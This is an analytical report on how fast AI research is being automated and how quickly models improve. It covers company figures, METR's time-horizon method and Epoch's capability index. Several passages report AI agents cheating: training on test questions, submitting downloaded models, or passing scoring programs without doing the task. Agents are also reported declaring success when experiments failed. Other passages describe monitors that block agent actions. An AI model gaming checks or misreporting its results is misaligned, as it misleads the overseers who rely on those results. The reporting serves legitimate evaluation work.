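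OpenAI warns against treating any of these numbers as a measure of research speed. Code and experiments are easy to count, but their relationship to progress is uncertain. As agents take over some tasks, the remaining tasks take more of researchers' effort and increasingly determine how fast research moves. Computing power may also become a tighter limit. The company therefore expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use, and it calls its measurement methods preliminary.

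### Code and judgement at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the codebase, the shared version that the company runs. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers 80% conservative, because its system fails to recognise some of Claude's code, and some of the remaining lines come from ordinary programs that generate code.

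The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labour, because it would never have assigned a person to them.

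Claude has become much better at engineering problems without a clear specification. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May. In one incident, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and in about two hours it found the single debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days.

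A Claude model judged these sessions as well. It counted a session as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. OpenAI's success rate includes tasks in which a person intervened, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable.

It is harder to measure whether Claude can decide what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed several Claude models the session up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

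This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one step in ten of a real session were a wrong turn and the rest were strong, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher on about 24% of all steps.

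The judge also had evidence that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. The test is better suited to comparing models with each other than with researchers. But with a sample of 129, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so chance may explain some of the rise from 51% to 64%.

Claude does far better when a person has set the goal, as in the training-code test described earlier, where its speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic recommends comparing the models' speedups with one another and with a skilled person's.

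### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure meant to cover AI research as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index along with figures on agent oversight and computing use. The index applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's research work. The scale runs from 0 to 5, and level 4 means that AI leads.

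Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint, Claude did at least large parts of the task in more than 90% of the work, so a person was still directing it closely in roughly two-thirds of all the work. None of the measured areas was fully autonomous.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across the industry.

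An agent leaves a detailed record of everything it does, but a researcher may have the decisive idea on a walk and never write down where it came from. If the records miss much of the human contribution, the index will be too high even if the rater makes no mistakes.

What "26% of the work" means also depends on how one counts the work. Suppose a team has ten tasks. Claude leads three that would each take a person two hours, and people lead seven that each take two days. Claude leads 30% of the tasks, but only about 5% of the work if we weight each task by how long it would take a person. Neither figure reflects how much each task matters to the next model.

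The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how much Claude improved. Many tasks may have been just below level 4 in February, so a modest improvement could have raised them all to level 4. It would help to know how the work is distributed within level 3, because another jump is likely if many tasks are near the top of that level.

### Whole research projects

An AI system can lead many separate tasks and still fail to take a project from a question to a reliable finding. The two models in Owen and Bye's test, described earlier, could write training code and launch experiments but could not invent a technique that came close to the human one.

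In April 2026, Anthropic obtained a much better result on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. In this kind of experiment, the strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. A good method gets the strong model to perform well despite these errors.

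The experiment had a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The score for a method was the share of the gap that it closed:

(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

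The agents had about ten times as many hours as two people working an ordinary week, though an agent's hour costs much less. Anthropic also says that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. That is a serious weakness, since small experiments are meant to produce findings that hold elsewhere. People had chosen the problem and created the scoring system. A group of agents trying to maximise a single score can find methods that work on one test and little else.

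Agents have done worse when experts judged the finished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been demanding judges because they had already answered the questions their own way. Even so, the agents failed at the research, not the programming, which fits what the companies report about their own staff's work.

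In a March 2026 *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues described the AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. With the organisers' consent, they had submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. One received scores high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. But people had picked the three papers from a larger batch, and workshops accept papers much more readily than the main conferences do. The result shows that a system can sometimes produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often it would do so without people choosing the best ones.

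In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra describe four attempts to produce a paper using six AI agents, each responsible for a different stage of research. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating the experiment. The fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. The agents tended to fall back on familiar methods from their training data, depart from the plan when it proved difficult, and declare success when the experiment had plainly failed. Newer models may well do these things less, but the agents in Owen and Bye's test were also less candid about their results than they should have been.

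PostTrainBench, a benchmark from March 2026, tests a smaller piece of AI research. An agent has ten hours on one high-end GPU to train a model that has had only pre-training to score as high as possible on a target benchmark. The best agent averaged 23%, while the developers' own post-trained versions of the models averaged 51%. The developers had far more time and computing power, but their versions have to be good at many things. On one test of calling software tools, an agent did beat the developers' version, by 89% to 67%.

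Some of the agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model and submitting it instead of training their own. Cheating makes automated research more work to supervise, because people have to check how an agent got a good result before they use it.

### Checks from outside

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's evidence several times. One review covered a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Claude, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

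METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems with this survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was close to zero. Anthropic told respondents in the heading and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a particular danger level. Anthropic also followed up with the five people who initially gave an answer higher than "unlikely", and one of them never directly answered the question.

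METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. It also argued that replacing a researcher is too high a bar for detecting acceleration. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction.

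METR had much better access for its later assessment, published in November. It spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers told METR they used AI mainly for assistance and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, understood METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model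 training on its own. This supports the general picture in Anthropic's own figures, though METR also thinks AI assistance has already sped up the company's progress considerably.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not reach a confident answer.

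Outsiders would depend less on such visits if companies regularly published a few well-chosen numbers. In their paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen indicators and recommend that companies and independent organisations start tracking them, with support from governments. They suggest that if a number is too sensitive to publish, companies could report it confidentially to a government, which might then release an industry-wide total. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish information on about half of the indicators, though often only partial information.

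| Proposed indicator | What the companies have published |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI research ability | Anthropic: the training-code and next-step tests |
| Staff surveys | Anthropic: staff estimates of their own productivity, and the survey about replacing a researcher |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | OpenAI: a statement that planning is a minimal share of agents' output |
| Reviews of how well oversight worked | Anthropic: an estimate that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site |
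| Incidents of AI subversion | Anthropic: the share of agent actions that its monitor blocks |
| Distribution of computing | Anthropic: safety's share in one week of July; OpenAI: how computing shifted between models after new restrictions |

Anthropic's monitoring figures are hard to interpret. In August, the company had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. A low rate of blocked actions could mean the agents behave well or the monitor misses a lot. A blocked action may also be an innocent mistake rather than an attempt to subvert anyone's control.

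Computing is easier to measure, but the figures are still ambiguous. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research, and about 12% of the portion that went to AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on expert labour than on computing.

The companies' accounts give no figures for how many researchers there are, how they divide their time, or how research spending is split between people and capital such as computing. They also don't include a randomised comparison of work with and without AI. A record of researchers' time would be especially useful because, if agents were taking over the execution of research, it should show fewer hours spent on coding and debugging and more on choosing questions and checking results. Because a researcher's hours are limited, they would be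 harder to exaggerate than counts of lines or tokens, which an agent can produce in any amount.

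## How fast are AI systems improving?

On the two most widely used measures, AI systems have improved faster since 2024 than in the years before. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, has doubled every three to four months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 or 15 points a year. But METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to test the best models, and both measures rely mostly on work that a computer can score.

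### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to express what a model can do in terms of human work. For most of 2026, METR measured it with a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI agent and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has completed the task,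 a researcher estimates its length.

Next, the model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and METR chooses *h* and *β* so that the curve best fits each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

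If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, a 67% chance for a one-hour task, and a 33% chance for a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* ÷ 4^(1/*β*). Real curves can be much flatter. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take METR's human testers, not how long a model works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The testers start each task with little context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and need longer than someone who already knows the project, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do 12 hours of an experienced employee's work.

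Even the 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

### From minutes to hours

METR's estimates have risen from a few minutes to most of a day's continuous work in about three years.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
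|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values are uncertain, especially the later ones. For Opus 4.5, METR's confidence interval runs from under 3 hours to about 12.

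The first five values also date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves slightly too flat. A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the strongest models' horizons were too long. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the recent pace, so it makes little difference to the trend.

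The choice of period makes a much larger difference. METR (2026) published the following doubling times in January, when it added new tasks and removed some flawed ones.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks | Yearly growth with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The familiar figure of "about seven months" comes from the longest period, which starts with GPT-2. METR did not rerun its earliest models on the new tasks, so the 196-day figure in the third column combines old estimates with new ones. Anthropic's figure of about four months is close to METR's 131 days. The 89-day figure is based on the shortest period and the fewest models, so one or two unusual results can affect it more.

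Some of the apparent speed comes from the new tasks. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper even though the models had not changed.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the doubling time less than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertain times and failed human attempts. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10%. If METR's people were all twice as slow as a typical expert, for example, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would be wrong if the error changed with the length of the task, as it might if METR had given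 the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

Doubling the time horizon may also be harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

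The doubling time was shortest while models were crossing this easy stretch. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes to an hour, doubling every 80 days. From there to Opus 4.5, it doubled every 113 days. Adding Opus 4.6 would make the later period look faster again, but its horizon is one of the least certain. I would therefore use four months as the working figure and treat 89 days as the fast end of the range.

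The pace may also depend on a temporary source of growth. A forum essay, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing, that spending can't keep growing much faster than their total computing.

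### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

Near this limit, the result depends heavily on the method of analysis. METR (2026) showed this in March with Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length, and without them the curve could drop more steeply.

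METR tried other reasonable changes, and most of them also reduced the estimate:

- Leaving out tasks that are publicly available brought it down to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks. Most of the drop came from a handful of optimisation problems, a kind of work at which Opus 4.6 is particularly good.
- Giving every model's curve the same steepness brought it down to a little over 8 hours. This version was the best at predicting results on tasks that METR had held back.
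- Allowing for errors in the task lengths reduced it by roughly 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of this figure. The longest tasks on the list are more likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty, since an agent may find a way to pass the scoring program without doing the task. METR's reviewers look for such attempts and rescore them. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 attempts at long tasks, but cheats in 15 of the 60. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure, and 53% if METR drops those attempts. With so few long tasks, a difference like this can move the curve's 50% crossing by many hours.

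METR extended its tests in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Longer tasks allow the tests to measure more capable models, but they also make the comparison with humans less reliable. Few organisations can pay several professionals to spend weeks on the same task, so METR has to rely more on estimates of how long people would need.

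### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI built the ECI from nearly 40 benchmarks so that harder ones could take over as easier ones saturated.

The method resembles comparing students who sat different exams. A statistical model gives each AI system a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. It then adjusts all these numbers together until they predict the known scores as well as possible:

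expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Suppose system A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, while system B was tested only on the hard one and scored 50%. Because A was tested on both, Epoch AI can tell how much harder the hard benchmark is, and can estimate that B would score above 90% on the easy one.

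The units are arbitrary, and a point doesn't correspond to any particular number of tasks or hours. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, which came out nearly 14 months later, at 150, so a point is one-twentieth of the difference between them. At 15 points a year, the best score rises one point about every 24 days.

| Record-holder | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
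| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. It also reports that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% around October 2024. The earlier rate is less certain, because estimates for models from before 2023 are poor.

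Both changes came at about the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to models with and without this training. Record-holders among reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the other models. The line for reasoning models was already nearly 5 points higher when the first of them appeared.

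From then until the summer of 2026, scores on the index rose at a nearly constant rate. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when the trend line was at 162.0. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which is harder to reconcile with a steady rate. The trend line gives about 168 for that date, so the model was roughly five months ahead. Its score was also at the top of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new records to fall.

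Some of that gap could come from changes in the index, because Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as new data arrive. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) that October. Epoch AI has also adopted a new statistical method, introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), to better estimate uncertainty. A few more releases should show whether the rate has really changed.

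Anthropic's own index, which uses a different set of tests, already shows signs of faster improvement. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Thomas, *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*). Some of the evidence comes from models Anthropic has never released, so an index of public models could miss part of the acceleration.

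### What to expect from one release

The expected gain from a release depends on the time since the last one. This table shows the expected gain at each rate for three intervals.

| Days between releases | Horizon, doubling every 196 days | Every 4 months | Every 89 days | ECI at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 points |
| 73 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 3 points |
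| 180 | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times | 7.4 points |

The middle row covers the interval between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 2.2, which is well above all three predictions. The Opus 4.5 figure predates METR's correction, so the true ratio could be as high as 2.8. But if we use only the private tasks for Opus 4.6, the ratio falls to between 1.3 and 1.7, about what a four-month doubling predicts, so whether this release was ahead of the trend depends on a few optimisation problems.

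Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5 on the ECI, while the trend predicted a gain of 3. Some of this gain was catching up, because Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the trend line for record-setting models when it came out, and Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below. A company's new model can therefore improve greatly on its last one without advancing the frontier.

Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new record-holder appeared every 53 days on average and raised the top score by about 2 points, with individual gains ranging from 0.3 to 6 points. For the record-holders of 2026, the 90% interval around a score is 5 or 6 points wide, so a typical gain is smaller than the uncertainty. A lasting change in the rate would be easier to see, because doubling it to 30 points a year would put the index about 7 points above the old trend after six months.

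### Work without a clear score

The two measures can give different results for the same models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150, but METR estimates their horizons at about 3.5 and 5.3 hours. The intervals overlap a lot, so the difference may be chance, but models can also have different strengths. When GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, Lee gave it 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. At 15 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress.

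Neither measure covers most of the judgement that goes into research. METR's standard tasks come with a goal and a test of success, so the agent doesn't have to choose the problem or decide what counts as a good answer. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test grades it. For example, code can pass its tests but be too badly organised to use.

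In its November update, METR tried to measure some of this missing work by asking models to design new tests of AI systems, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but the first is close to the daily work of METR's own researchers, and a model would need to be good at such work to run a research programme.

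In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart is badly misleading about real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

Naam is right that fixed tasks with automatic scoring leave out much of what makes research difficult. The slow growth in OpenAI's data is weaker evidence that agents are improving slowly. Researchers may have been giving agents harder jobs of the same length, which would affect both this growth and the company's success rates. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but its results don't show how many of a researcher's actual jobs resemble those tasks.

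## Can one release bring a leap in capability?

A single release can put a company several months ahead of its own trend. Claude Mythos Preview probably did this for Anthropic in April 2026, although the company's next models improved at about the old rate. Other apparent leaps come more from how a test converts ability into a score, or from better software around the model.

### The Mythos Preview jump

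Anthropic didn't offer Mythos Preview to the public, so most of the evidence comes from its system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. There, Anthropic introduced the AECI, its version of the ECI. The AECI applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier record-setting models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three break points between the lines, which gave ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

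The blog essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes at both ends of this range. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. Both fits use the same models and scores. The later break leaves only two models, two months apart, on the steep line, so its slope comes almost entirely from one jump. The earlier break spreads that jump over more than four months.

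The size of the jump is also uncertain. Anthropic's text doesn't give the gap in points, so the essay's scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview are readings from the chart. A gain of 8 points would have taken about six months at the old rate. Nine days later, in the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models, or about five months ahead of the trend. That figure is probably better because it compares the model with the whole trend rather than with one earlier model's score.

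### Reasons for doubt

One model can't establish a new rate, and release dates are somewhat arbitrary. If Mythos Preview had come out a month later with the same score, the 8-point gain would have taken three months instead of two, and the yearly rate would have been 32 points instead of 48.

Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most existing benchmarks were also too easy to measure the model's capability precisely. The company may pay more attention to its internal tests than to public ones during development, which would inflate the model's scores.

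Ramez Naam, who also criticized METR's chart, tried to convert the score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, he used a Claude model for the conversion, and at least one older model's score on his graph doesn't match its public score.

The worry about internal tests has reasonable answers. Anthropic scored all its models in the same way, so consistently favouring those tests would raise the whole line without bending it. The company also repeated the analysis without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models, and the ratio stayed fairly stable.

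Size better explains the jump. Mythos models belong to a larger class than Opus models. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its size, since Opus 4.7 landed almost exactly on the earlier trend line. The improvement in ability is still real, but a company gets this kind of gain only when it moves to a larger class of model, so it's a poor guide to the next release.

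Anthropic attributes the jump to human research. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company says it can't publish the details. If its account is right, the jump was not an early sign of AI systems speeding up their own development.

### What the next models showed

If Mythos Preview had started a faster trend, the next models should have moved even further from the old line. The table starts from its score of 158.9 in Anthropic's June analysis and extends it at three rates. (The score is lower than the 161 on the original chart, partly because Anthropic re-estimates every score when it adds a model.)

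| Model | At 15.6 points a year | At 28.8 | At 67.4 | Measured, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | 161.6 | 163.9 | 170.5 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) |
| Opus 5, July | 163.5 | 167.4 | 178.9 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) |

The fastest rate is clearly wrong. The middle rate is harder to rule out because it fits the June result and falls just outside the July interval, but the old rate fits both results better.

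In June, Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued, "simply shifted up" by the Mythos Preview jump. This report calls such a shift a step. In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus-class model to score above the old trend line. Anthropic did not interpret this as further acceleration, but called the picture "not conclusive".

The essay converted the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview and calculated that, if the acceleration lasted, monthly doublings would raise the horizon to more than five years of full-time work by the end of 2026. It called this outcome unlikely, and the June and July scores do not support it.

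The jump also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. In June, Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, scored only half a point above the trend for record-setting models on Epoch AI's public index. Opus 4.6 had been about 2 points below that trend. Mythos 5 was 2.4 points ahead of Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index, and if the gap on Epoch's index was similar, Mythos Preview was also close to Epoch's trend when it came out. Much of Anthropic's leap may therefore have been catching up with other companies, which supports Naam's reading even if his conversion contains errors.

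METR reopened the question in November, when it estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. A single jump inflates such an estimate. If a year that would otherwise bring 13.6 points also includes a 5.8-point jump, the total gain is 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. The Mythos Preview jump therefore probably explains part of METR's figure, but later models must have contributed too.

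### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people who completed the same level. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day.

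ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

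| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness adds 36 points. Measuring the model's contribution therefore requires comparing models on the same harness. With the Standard harness, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, about 55 points below Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% against 7.8%, mixes the two harnesses, a mistake TNW had also made in its own launch coverage.

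The adapter also helped Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that retained Sol's reasoning and condensed its conversations. Tripling Sol's 7.8% would give about 23%, so Astra would be far ahead of it with either harness.

Astra's lead over Opus 5 is less certain. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent harness, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software. This is the vendor's own claim, and the score can be compared with Astra's only if both models played the same hidden games. If the claim holds up, Opus 5 could already solve the games in July, and it scored 30% mostly because it was hard to play with only its own notes.

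Keeping good notes is still an ability. ARC Prize believes a future AI with fully general intelligence should succeed with the Standard harness. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability, but stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### How steady ability produces jumps

Even with the same harness, the score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. A jump like this can happen even when ability rises at a constant rate, because scores between 0% and 100% often follow the S-shaped logistic curve used in the ECI.

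Let *x* be the model's ability minus the difficulty of the task, with the steepness of the curve set to 1. If *x* rises from −4 to 2 in steps of one unit, the chance of success rises from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The first step adds 3 points and the steps on either side of 50% add 23 each, though the model improves by the same amount every time.

We can convert the ARC-AGI-3 scores back into values of *x*. For the best score with the Standard harness, *x* rose by about 4.5 units in the four months from March to July and by about 1.4 units in the six weeks from July to September. Both rates are roughly one unit a month, so the 33-point gain in September did not require *x* to rise faster. This check is rough because it uses only three scores, and the benchmark is too new for us to know how fast its scores would have risen before.

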